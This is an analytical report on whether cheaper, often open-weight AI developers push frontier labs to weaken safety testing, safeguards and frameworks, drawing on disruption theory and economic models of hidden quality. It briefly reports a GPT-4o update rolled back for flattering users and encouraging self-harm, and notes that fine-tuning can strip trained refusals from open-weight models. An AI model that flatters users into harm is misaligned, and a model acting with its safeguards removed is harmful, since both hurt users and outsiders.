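# Do cheaper AI entrants erode the safety standards of leading developers?

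## The question, the companies and what counts as a safety standard

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also publish policies on how much risk they will accept, guard their models against theft and train them to refuse harmful requests. Most of these safety practices began as voluntary, and many still are. These companies now compete with cheaper suppliers, several of them Chinese, whose models anyone can download and run.

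Safety work costs money and can delay a release, so a company that loses customers to cheaper rivals might cut it. It might instead sell safety as a reason to pay more, and the rivals might become more careful as they grow. Business scholars call the general pattern low-end disruption, in which a cheaper product starts out worse, satisfies the less demanding customers, then improves until it displaces the established one. Safety standards could hold or fall whether or not AI follows this pattern.

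### Incumbents and entrants

The industry calls the most capable models of the moment "frontier" models. A frontier incumbent is an established developer of these models, namely OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) or Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). An entrant is a newer or cheaper supplier that competes for the incumbents' customers. The main examples are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM).

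The entrants' best models trail the incumbents' by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each downloadable model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day between releases, and it stood at 93 days on 3 December. The measure excludes models the incumbents have built but not released. The gap looks wider in hacking, which matters a good deal for safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best downloadable model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

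When the entrants became serious rivals matters because an incumbent can only react to competition it knows about or expects. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out on its own) that built Anthropic's revenue. If this is roughly right, an incumbent's decision to drop a safety practice in 2024 or early 2025 is weak evidence of pressure from entrants, unless the company was anticipating their competition.

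### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which few well-known models do.

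Whether a company is an entrant depends on its place in the market, not on whether it releases open weights. Most entrants do, but so do some established companies. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Amazon's Ergo is the strongest open-weight model from the United States by Raschka's measure.

Publishing a model's weights removes several of the developer's controls. A filter that screens requests sits outside the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave it off. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are more durable, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove them. The developer also cannot see who uses the copies or for what, and cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025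 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. A hosting site can delete a model, which stops casual users, but copies on other machines remain.

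A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. A mistake in a closed model may last only days, while the same mistake in an open-weight model stays in circulation, so the developer has to do almost all of its safety work before release. Some of that work can last after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues mention a test on gpt-oss in which such filtering did not work.

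Open weights also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways they cannot examine a closed one, and an organisation with sensitive records can run the model without sending those records to anyone.

### The practices that make up the standard

A safety standard is a practice that a developer follows, or that others expect it to follow, to limit harm. One such practice is testing before release. Developers run fixed sets of questions and tasks that probe for dangerous knowledge, and they employ "red teams", people who attack the model as a hostile user would. Another is the use of safeguards: the trained refusals and filters already described, account monitoring, and identity checks on users who want sensitive functions. Securing the weights also counts, because a thief who copied a closed model could strip its protections and would hold something more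 capable than most open-weight models.

The remaining practices are publishing safety frameworks and reporting test results. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will apply if it finds them. It usually centers on conditional promises. For example, a company may promise that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, it will tighten security and monitoring before deploying the model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also note that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set, and that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply. Developers report test results in documents called system cards or model cards, which usually accompany a release.

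These practices can change independently. A company might publish longer reports while shortening its tests, or weaken a promise in its framework while improving its filters, so a finding about one practice does not establish how the others have changed.

Governments got the companies to agree to the first common version of this list before any law required it. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that these four, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made eight commitments. These included testing their systems before release, partly with independent experts, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The administration was preparing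 an executive order at the time and promised to seek legislation.

The next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was stricter. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was among the 16. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in neither group. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so, read literally, they exclude a model that trails the leaders by three months.

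Companies fell short of their pledges before cheap entrants were much of a threat, so a broken pledge is not by itself a sign of low-cost competition. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated a report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British government's testers that access.

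### What "erode" can mean

The word "erode" conflates several processes that require different evidence. In a mix effect, average safety falls because customers move to less careful suppliers, even though no supplier changes its practices. In a response effect, competition from entrants causes an incumbent to strengthen or weaken its own safety practices. In a catch-up effect, an entrant adopts stronger safety practices as its product improves or its customers become more demanding.

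An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how large the mix effect can be. Suppose that incumbents block 95% of harmful requests and entrants block 40%. If *s* is the entrants' share of use, the average across the market is

(1 − *s*) × 95 + *s* × 40.

With entrants at 10% of use, the average block rate is 89.5%. With entrants at 40%, it is 73%, so the proportion of harmful requests that get through rises from 10.5% to 27% even though no company has changed anything. If the incumbents respond by loosening their filters to block 90%, the average drops to 70%. That is a further loss of 3 points, compared with 16.5 from customers moving to entrants. With usage shares unchanged and incumbents still at 95%, entrants would have to raise their block rate from 40% to about 81% to bring the average back to 89.5%.

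The calculation assumes that harmful requests spread across suppliers as ordinary ones do, which is doubtful. Someone planning a crime has reason to look for the most permissive model that can do the job. If everyone with bad intentions did so, the effective figure would be 40% whatever the entrants' market share, and whether even one capable, careless supplier existed would matter more than how much it sold.

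Only the response effect bears on whether entrants erode the leading developers' standards. But the public is exposed to all three effects at once, and a large mix effect can look from outside like a general decline in standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives an example. Anthropic flagged that its model Claude Opus 4 could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, after an update in May 2025, scored higher on general benchmarks, and DeepSeek released it openly with minimal constraints. These benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Even so, DeepSeek was clearly less cautious, and that difference did not require any change at Anthropic.

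The response effect is harder to establish because incumbents also compete with one another. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. For OpenAI, that competitor could be another incumbent, such as Google, or an entrant, such as Moonshot. Evidence of hurried testing therefore supports the response effect only if there is also some reason to attribute the hurry to entrants.

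An entrant's open release can also affect what an incumbent considers acceptable to release, even if the entrant takes none of its customers. Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline, and that baseline may be the models competitors already offer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might and asked whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because one or more existing open models came close on most tests. OpenAI also had a separate reason for release, since it found that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's own "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk.

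Z.ai may be a case of catch-up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the company wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, describes a staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined the model first, more users then got access, and the weights were released only after safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, and one careful release does not show a settled practice.

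### What buyers can see, and who bears the harm

Competition puts more pressure on some safety practices than on others. A firm choosing a coding assistant can try it for a week and notice that it deletes files, but cannot see whether the developer spent two days or two months testing whether the model could help someone misuse pathogens. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the problems that arose in training and the results of internal tests.

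Economists call a market with hidden quality a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so sellers have little reason to spend money on quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment that simulated such a market. Participants decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality, and the amount of information they saw about the systems varied. Even a simple badge could reduce the use of bad systems, provided that low ratings reliably identified them. Quality in the experiment meant accuracy, which buyers want for their own benefit, so a badge for something that protects only other people would probably influence them less.

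Safety practices also differ in who would bear the harm they are meant to prevent. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the standard result in law and economics that markets give companies some incentive to make products safe for the people who buy them. Harm that falls on neither the buyer nor the seller is an externality, and companies are likely to spend too little on preventing it. For example, a fake pornographic image harms the woman whose face appears in it, who is not a customer of the company whose model produced it.

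Crossing the two distinctions gives four situations, here with hypothetical examples.

| | Buyers can judge it beforehand | Buyers cannot judge it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on the buyer | An assistant deletes files during a trial | A flaw appears only on rare inputs, months later |
| Harm falls on outsiders | An image tool readily undresses photographs of strangers | The developer skipped tests for help with biological weapons |

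Customers will turn away from the file-deleting assistant even if no regulator acts. They can also see the problem with the image tool, but they may not mind it, and some will prefer a product that refuses less. A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may still spend money to avoid the problem. Weapons tests are the hardest case because a developer could skip them without losing a sale, so the pressure to run them has to come from the law, its reputation, its staff or its own promises. Most safety frameworks focus on dangers of this kind.

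## Disruption theory and the attempts to test it

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the theory of disruption to explain why well-run companies lose their markets. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) argues that many of these companies could have made the new products that displaced theirs, but lost because they listened to their best customers and invested where profits were highest. The usual explanations in the 1990s were that a new technology was too complex for the leading firms, that their managers misjudged it, or that large organisations change slowly. Christensen's book is about market position rather than safety, but it is the best-known account of how incumbents react to cheap entrants, and whether those entrants change an incumbent's safety practices depends partly on that reaction.

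### How disruption works

Disruption starts with incumbents that keep improving their products, according to *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015). The article calls an improvement "sustaining" if it makes a good product better in the eyes of the incumbent's existing customers, as a clearer picture does for a television. Sustaining improvements, whether small steps or major breakthroughs, help the company sell to its most demanding customers, who are usually also the most profitable.

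Products often improve faster than customers can use the improvements, which is called overshoot. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Christensen and the consultant Michael Raynor recall that typists in 1983 often had to pause while the computer's chip caught up. Twenty years later, ordinary processors were faster than most people needed. Customers whose needs are already met have little reason to pay for the next improvement, so an entrant can win them with a product that is worse by the usual measures but "good enough" and cheaper or more convenient.

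The incumbent could compete for these customers, but it usually has better uses for the money. Interviews with managers in the disk-drive industry showed that their companies' budgeting favoured projects with high margins and large, familiar markets, and that even senior managers found it hard to move money elsewhere. Giving up the least profitable customers also raises the average margin on those who remain, so each withdrawal looks sensible at the time.

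Several cheap entrants usually arrive together. While the incumbent still serves the low end, its higher costs keep prices up, and the entrants can make money by charging a little less. Once the incumbent leaves, the entrants compete only with one another and prices fall. The more capable entrants avoid this price competition by improving their products and pursuing the next tier of customers, where they again face a rival with higher costs. Mainstream customers switch only when the cheaper product meets their standard, and disruption has occurred when they start to buy it in volume.

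Christensen first saw this pattern in computer disk drives. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) recount in *Disruptive Innovation* that incumbents tended to lead when an innovation increased storage capacity or recording density, which their customers had always wanted. When the innovation was a smaller, lighter and more rugged drive that improved neither measure, entrants led and the incumbents languished or failed. This happened across several generations of drive.

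In steel, the entrants were minimills, plants that melt scrap instead of making steel from ore. Nucor, the most successful minimill company, began with reinforcing bar for concrete, which earned lower margins than sheet steel. According to *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor's Deloitte essay defending the theory, Nucor took in $21 million in 1966 and US Steel $4.4 billion, and in 2012 both took in a little over $19 billion. Christensen and colleagues attribute the slow climb to the minimills' casting technology, which took decades to improve. Personal computers improved much faster, and Compaq needed only 12 years to catch up with DEC, the leading maker of minicomputers.

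Many successful newcomers are not disrupters in this sense. Uber started by offering a better ride to people who already took taxis, and taxi firms had not been giving those customers more than they needed. When an entrant targets an incumbent's main customers with a better product, Christensen and colleagues expect the incumbent to speed up its own improvements and fight back, usually successfully. In the disk-drive study, only 6% of entrants that tried this succeeded.

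### Whether the case histories fit

The historian Jill Lepore re-examined the book's main cases (disk drives, excavators, department stores and steel) in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. According to Slate's (2014) summary of her argument, Seagate, which Christensen treated as the classic victim in disk drives, was still an industry leader, while many of the entrants had failed. US Steel was still the largest American steelmaker, and Lepore blamed its troubles more on labour problems than on minimills. She also considered the theory circular, because its supporters could explain any company's failure by saying it had not disrupted itself.

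Raynor replied that disruption can happen without the incumbent going bankrupt or the disrupter succeeding forever. Christensen had counted a disk-drive company as a success if it reached $50 million in revenue, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989. Any such cutoff is arbitrary, but Lepore did not show that a different one would change the result. On steel, Raynor pointed to Nucor's faster growth and higher profits. But those figures also fit Lepore's explanation, since a steelmaker hampered by old labour contracts would have grown more slowly than Nucor too.

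Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined all 77 examples in Christensen's first two books and published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review as *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case, about 80 people in all. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) reports that 58% of the experts were academics, and the others were people who had written industry histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. The experts answered anonymously, and the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end. Where experts on the same case disagreed, the study used the answer that favoured the theory.

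| Element | What the experts judged to be true | Cases (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Improving incumbents | Established firms were improving before the newcomer arrived | 53 |
| Overshoot | The improvement exceeded what most customers could absorb | 17 |
| Ability to respond | Established firms could have made a simpler, cheaper and profitable product, and no legal barrier stopped them | 47 |
| Displacement | Leading firms "floundered", which the interviewers explained as losing significant market share | 48 |
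| All four | | 7 |

The seven complete cases include Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. The figure of 47 counts incumbents that could have responded. The survey did not cover whether they tried, so it does not show that all 47 failed to use that ability.

The total is low mostly because only 17 cases showed overshoot, so at most 17 could have had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have all of them by chance, so seven is little evidence that the elements tend to occur together. The experts often gave a simpler reason for an incumbent's decline. Computer animation, for example, replaced hand drawing because hand drawing cost too much, not because hand-drawn animation was better than audiences wanted. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions had made large scale more profitable, which left room for fewer companies, old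 or new. In at least 30%, so many newcomers entered a growing market that some were bound to find a better business model than the incumbents had.

However, the overshoot question was stricter than the theory requires. It concerned "most customers", whereas Christensen and colleagues require only that the incumbent has exceeded the needs of a neglected group at the bottom of the market.

The economist Joshua Gans suggested a different count in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He would drop the 24 cases without improving incumbents, because the theory was never about badly run or stagnant firms. He would also ignore overshoot, since a company can serve its current customers well and still lose its market, and would count a company as disrupted only if it never recovered. The published totals imply only that incumbents floundered in between 24 and 48 of the remaining 53 cases,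 and fewer would meet the stricter test of failure. Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot cannot be ignored, because Christensen uses it to explain why the low end is open to entrants at all. Christensen and Raynor had also chosen the 77 cases themselves, which should have favoured the theory.

*Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of responses by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, includes two further objections from Vázquez Sampere. He argues that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The second objection has some force, because a single person's opinion must have decided many of the cases. Scattered mistakes would not change the totals much, as King and Baatartogtokh point out, but a question that misstated the theory would affect every case in the same direction.

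### Definition and prediction

Danneels had already raised a more basic problem in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), that Christensen gives no clear criteria for deciding whether a technology is disruptive. Christensen described disruptive products as typically simpler, cheaper and more convenient, but DVDs had better pictures than videocassettes from the start. Danneels also noted that Amazon started in the mainstream market, not at the low end. King and Baatartogtokh's experts still put Amazon among the cases that best fit the theory, which is possible because the four elements they assessed did not include starting at the low end.

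Danneels proposed defining a disruptive technology as one that changes the qualities on which companies compete. Disk drive makers, for example, began to compete on size once capacity exceeded what a group of customers needed.

Danneels pointed out that Christensen also built the theory from technologies that succeeded. Others that might have looked just as threatening, such as the Iridium satellite phone system, failed. Gans argues in Digitopoly's *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013) that if every technology that seemed threatening turned out to be so, incumbents would learn to adopt them in time, but the great majority of these technologies turn out not to be threats. A manager who ignores a cheap rival is therefore usually right, even if the exceptions are expensive.

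Some of Christensen's own forecasts were wrong. In 2007 Christensen expected the iPhone to fail, and in 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. Better scanners have since confined ultrasound to specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen and colleagues later said that the iPhone disrupted laptops rather than other phones. That may be true, but the theory is hard to refute if its proponents can decide afterwards which product was disrupted.

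Defenders of the theory have tested its predictions. Christensen (2018) and three coauthors report that forecasts published in 2004 agreed with later events in four of six industries. They also describe Raynor's work on 48 ventures started by the chipmaker Intel. Researchers who did not know the outcomes used the theory to predict which ventures would survive, and it significantly improved their predictions, in the statistical sense. In a second experiment, business students at three universities judged six disguised business plans from the same set, received basic instruction in the theory and then judged six more. They did better after the instruction. Raynor puts the gain in accuracy at up to 50%.

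These results are encouraging, though the coauthors say that the sample was small and that survival is a crude substitute for market leadership. The ventures also all belonged to one company. King suggests that the Intel results may show only that firms are better at sustaining innovation than at other kinds. The experiments give some support to using the theory to pick promising ventures, but much less to using it to forecast that a particular incumbent will fall. Konno (2026), who reviewed 149 documents on the subject, still lists ambiguity and limited predictive power among the main criticisms.

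### Why incumbents hold back

Part of the theory has stronger support than the whole. Incumbent disk-drive makers were slow to adopt new formats, and the economist Mitsuru Igami estimated why. One possible reason is cannibalisation, in which a company's new product takes sales from its old one. In an invented example, a new drive would earn $60 million in profit, but $40 million of that would replace profit from the incumbent's older drive. An entrant would gain $60 million by launching it, while the incumbent would gain only $20 million. But if a rival is about to launch the drive and take the $40 million anyway, the incumbent has a reason to launch first.

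Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, weighed these opposing motives using data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. An earlier draft, Igami (2011), explains the method. Igami first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, then what profits each company could expect with a given number of competitors. The next step was to find the launch costs that best explained what the companies did. Igami then simulated the industry with companies that ignored cannibalisation to measure how much of the delay it caused.

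In the published version, cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents held back even though launching cost them substantially less than it cost entrants and they had strong reasons to move before rivals. This fits Christensen's claim that incumbents often can respond but do not. However, it does not require overshoot or managers who fail to see the threat, because a company that understood its situation perfectly would also have delayed.

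### What the theory implies for safety

Christensen's diagrams usually reduce a product to one quality, performance, and show how much of it each group of customers needs. But most products have many qualities, and Danneels lists more than a dozen for cars, including crash safety. How the theory applies to safety therefore depends on how customers regard safety, and they might regard it in two quite different ways.

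Customers might count spending on safety as excess, though this is hard to imagine when the harm would fall on them. When King and Baatartogtokh asked an expert whether surgery had overshot its patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, the expert wondered what that would look like: "too little risk of death?" But customers who care only about a product's usefulness to them would count any spending on protecting strangers as excess. Some safeguards may even make the product worse for them. If a filter sometimes blocks legitimate requests, an entrant that leaves it out offers a product that is better for them as well as cheaper.

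If leading developers offer more safety than cost-conscious customers want, those customers move to less careful suppliers, which is the mix effect. Under the theory, the incumbent retreats to customers who will pay for more, perhaps banks and hospitals that need assurance about how a model behaves. Its own standards could hold or even rise while its market share shrinks. The response effect would come later. Christensen and colleagues describe disruption as eroding an incumbent's market share first and its profits afterwards. Once the incumbent has no more demanding customers to retreat to, safety work has to compete for a smaller budget.

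Alternatively, customers may treat some level of safety as part of "good enough". Mainstream buyers would then refuse to switch until an entrant reached that level, so an entrant that wanted their business would have to improve. This catch-up effect would stop at whatever level the buyers demanded, which could be well below what the incumbents provide. Incumbents could then cut back to the same level without losing customers, so entrants' standards could rise while the leaders' fell. Customer demand would also not support practices that buyers cannot check, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Both readings may hold, for different customers or different practices.

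The theory also implies that cheap rivals at the bottom of the market put less pressure on a leader's release schedule than rivals that compete for its main customers. An incumbent can leave low-end customers to the entrants, but it defends its best customers by improving faster. For an AI developer, that could mean releasing models sooner, with less time to test them. Usage and price data could show whether today's entrants compete at the low end or head-on. If they compete head-on, disruption theory may be the wrong theory to apply, but the threat to testing time is more immediate.

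Igami's result concerns disk drives, but it suggests another reason for an incumbent not to launch a cheap model with fewer safeguards, which is that it would take customers from the incumbent's own expensive, well-guarded model. This reason should weaken once entrants are taking those customers anyway. Christensen and colleagues advise incumbents in this situation to keep improving the main product and set up a separate division for the cheap one. A developer that followed this advice could end up with a different safety standard for each product, and anyone who looked only at its flagship model would miss the change.

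### How to tell the two readings apart

The most direct evidence of whether safety is part of "good enough" comes from demanding customers who consider switching. Suppose banks can choose between an incumbent's model and an equally able, cheaper one from an entrant. If they buy the cheaper model without asking about safeguards, they regard the incumbent's extra safety work as excess. If they start buying it only after the entrant adds safeguards or publishes test results, safety is part of "good enough". Reluctance alone would not show this, because a bank might be worried about sending its data abroad. Researchers could check whether the reluctance disappears when the bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

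The order in which entrants improve also helps show whether customers require better safety practices. If entrants win mainstream customers on ability and price without improving their safety practices, those customers were not asking for more. If demanding customers do require better practices, entrants should improve them before or while winning those customers, starting with whatever the customers can test or write into a contract.

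Comparing incumbents' cheap models with their flagships can also help test whether customers see safety as more than they need. A developer that thinks its price-sensitive customers see it that way will reduce safeguards on its cheap models and keep them on its flagship. If customers at every level insist on a minimum, the cheap models should meet it too. The comparison has to account for differences in the models' abilities, because a model that cannot help with a dangerous task needs fewer protections against it.

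If cheaper entrants, rather than other incumbents, caused a company to weaken a safety practice, the change should come after the company lost customers to entrants or began to expect to, and it should be largest in the products that compete with them most directly. If the company weakened the practice across all its models in the week another incumbent released a rival flagship, that would suggest competition among the leaders was the cause.

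Laws and intermediaries can make all of these signs harder to interpret. If an entrant adds safeguards because a government requires them, practices the law doesn't cover are better evidence of what customers want. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model may add its own filters. Its customers could then care a great deal about safety and pay for it, while the model's developer sees no demand for it.

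## Economic models of competition and safety

Disruption theory deals mainly with qualities that customers can judge for themselves, such as a disk drive's storage capacity. Customers of an AI developer usually cannot see how thoroughly it tested a model for dangerous abilities. Economists model products differently depending on whether buyers can see their quality, and the two kinds of model give nearly opposite predictions about how a cheap competitor affects quality. Since 2024, several economists and computer scientists have also built models of the AI industry.

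### When buyers cannot see quality

The economist George Akerlof introduced the idea of a market for lemons in a 1970 paper. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make and is worth 12 to a buyer, while a bad one costs 6 and is worth 7. If half the products on sale are good and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, 9.50. Makers of the good product would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. Buyers then realise that only bad products remain and will pay no more than 7. Nobody sells the good product, even though buyers would pay enough to cover its cost if they could identify it.

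Many sellers escape this trap because they want repeat custom. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, worked out how high a price has to be for that motive to hold quality up. The simplest version has a firm that sells one unit a year, and four quantities:

- *p*, the price of a unit that buyers believe to be of high quality
- *cH*, the cost of making a high-quality unit
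- *cL*, the lower cost of making a low-quality unit
- *r*, the yearly interest rate, which converts future profits into today's money

Buyers learn the product's quality only after paying. If the firm ever sells them low quality at the high price, they will never again pay the firm more than *cL*, so its later profits are zero.

A firm that keeps its quality up earns *p* − *cH* this year and every year after. A yearly payment that starts next year and never ends is worth 1/*r* times the payment today, so honesty is worth (*p* − *cH*)(1 + 1/*r*). A firm that cuts quality earns *p* − *cL*, once. Keeping quality therefore pays if

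(*p* − *cH*)(1 + 1/*r*) ≥ *p* − *cL*.

Multiplying both sides by *r* and cancelling the term *rp*, which appears on each side, gives

*p* ≥ *cH* + *r*(*cH* − *cL*).

The price has to exceed the cost of high quality by a year's interest on the money the firm could save by cheating once.

With *cH* = 10, *cL* = 6 and *r* = 0.1, the firm needs a price of at least 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 10.40 to keep quality high. At that price, honesty and cheating are both worth 4.40. If an entrant pushes the price down to 10.20, honesty is worth 2.20 and cheating 4.20, so the firm does better by cutting quality. It would still make 0.20 on every high-quality unit, but that leaves too little future profit to deter it from cheating.

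A cheap entrant does not always push the price that low. In Shapiro's model, buyers understand the firm's incentives and would not believe a promise of high quality at 10.20. A newcomer that wants to sell high quality must first sell at a loss while it earns a reputation, then recover the loss from its later margin. A rival that openly sells low quality at 6 attracts only buyers who would pay less than 4.40 extra for high quality. The others keep paying 10.40, so the firm that serves them has no reason to change. Quality is at risk when the incumbent cuts its price to keep customers who still trust it.

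Entrants can also raise the price the incumbent needs. If the firm expects a 10% chance each year that a rival will take its market however the firm behaves, its future profits are worth less today, as if the interest rate had risen from 10% to about 22%. The required price rises from 10.40 to about 10.89. An incumbent that expects disruption therefore has a weaker reason to protect its reputation, even before it loses any customers.

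The example so far assumes that buyers discover a cut within a year, which is optimistic for AI safety. If they discover it only with probability *q* each year, the same reasoning gives

*p* ≥ *cH* + (*r*/*q*)(*cH* − *cL*).

At *q* = 0.1 the firm needs a price of 14, and at *q* = 0.01 it needs 50. If nobody can ever find out, no price is high enough. Outside testing and published reports raise *q*, so they can protect a safety practice from price competition even if they do not make buyers care more about it.

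Much safety work, including testing before release, costs about the same however many customers a developer has. Suppose skipping this work would save an amount *F* each year, but discovery would end the developer's profits. The developer then has a financial reason to do the work if its yearly profit before safety costs is at least *F*(1 + *r*/*q*), where *r* is the discount rate and *q* is the yearly chance of discovery. If the work costs $100 million a year and *r* and *q* are both 0.1, the threshold is $200 million. A developer that expects far larger profits could lose a good deal of business to entrants and still have reason to keep testing. Expected profits matter more than current ones, so a company that loses money today can also meet the condition.

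All of this depends on customers leaving once they learn that a developer has lowered its safety standards. They might stay even after learning that it had skipped tests of whether its model could help someone build weapons. In that case, however high its prices, the developer would not need to run those tests to protect its reputation with customers.

### When buyers can see quality

Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 that two firms have a reason to offer different levels of quality when customers can see the difference. If both offer the same quality, customers buy whichever product is cheaper, and the firms cut prices until neither makes a profit. If one firm's product is clearly better, that firm can sell at a higher price to the customers who care most about quality, while the other serves the rest.

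A simplified example with no production costs gives an idea of the sizes involved. Each of 100 buyers values a product at its quality score times a personal number, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An incumbent with quality 10 and no competitor charges 5 and sells to 50 buyers. When an entrant with quality 5 arrives and each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the results are as follows.

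| | Before entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's price | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Incumbent's buyers | 50 | 57 |
| Incumbent's profit | 250 | 163 |
| Entrant's price | | 0.71 |
| Entrant's buyers | | 29 |
| Entrant's profit | | 20 |
| Average quality of products bought | 10 | 8.3 |

The average falls only because of the mix effect, since the incumbent's product is as good as before and more people buy it. The entrant has little incentive to catch up. If it could raise its quality to 9 at no cost, its profit would drop from 20 to about 9, because the products would be so similar that the firms would have to compete on price. The incumbent has slightly more incentive to improve than it did alone. Raising its quality from 10 to 11 would have added 25 to its profit before entry and adds about 28 afterwards, as long as the entrant stays at 5.

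In this example, the incumbent's price falls by more than 40% with no loss of quality. If buyers could not see quality, the same fall could destroy it, because the firm could save money by cutting quality without their noticing.

Uri Ronnen added a legal minimum for quality to this kind of model in 1991. The minimum binds only the cheap firm, but when that firm improves its product, the two products become more similar and price competition increases. The premium firm then improves its own product to restore some of the difference. Because each further improvement is more expensive, the gap still ends up narrower than before. Both products are better, and buyers pay less for the quality they get. If AI safety worked this way, a law that forced entrants to add safeguards would lead the incumbents to add more too.

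These models apply well to safety features that customers can check and want for themselves. A premium tier needs enough customers who will pay for it, so the models apply poorly to safeguards that protect only people other than the customer.

### An entrant under less scrutiny

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, ask how much training data a new AI company needs to outperform an established one. In their model, each company chooses how much of its data to label with the most useful answers and how much with the safest ones. The two sets of answers differ, so training on safe answers lowers performance somewhat. Each company tries to perform as well as possible without exceeding a limit on safety violations, beyond which its reputation would suffer. The new company's limit is looser, on the grounds that regulators and the public watch large companies more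 closely. All users choose the company whose AI performs better.

The entrant can win with a finite amount of data even if the incumbent has an infinite amount. More data removes the errors that come from having too few examples, but the incumbent still gives up some performance to stay within its safety limit. An entrant with no limit trains only for performance, so it just needs enough data to bring its own errors below that fixed loss.

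With a less extreme incumbent, the entrant's advantage grows with the size of the incumbent's dataset. While that dataset is small, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows with the 0.75 power of the incumbent's data, based on a figure that other researchers estimated for language models. The entrant then needs 8 times as much data when the incumbent has 16 times as much. Past a certain size, more data doesn't protect the incumbent any further. If regulators hold the two companies to similar limits, entry gets much harder. Each time the performance advantage from the entrant's looser limit halves, the entrant needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much once that advantage is small.

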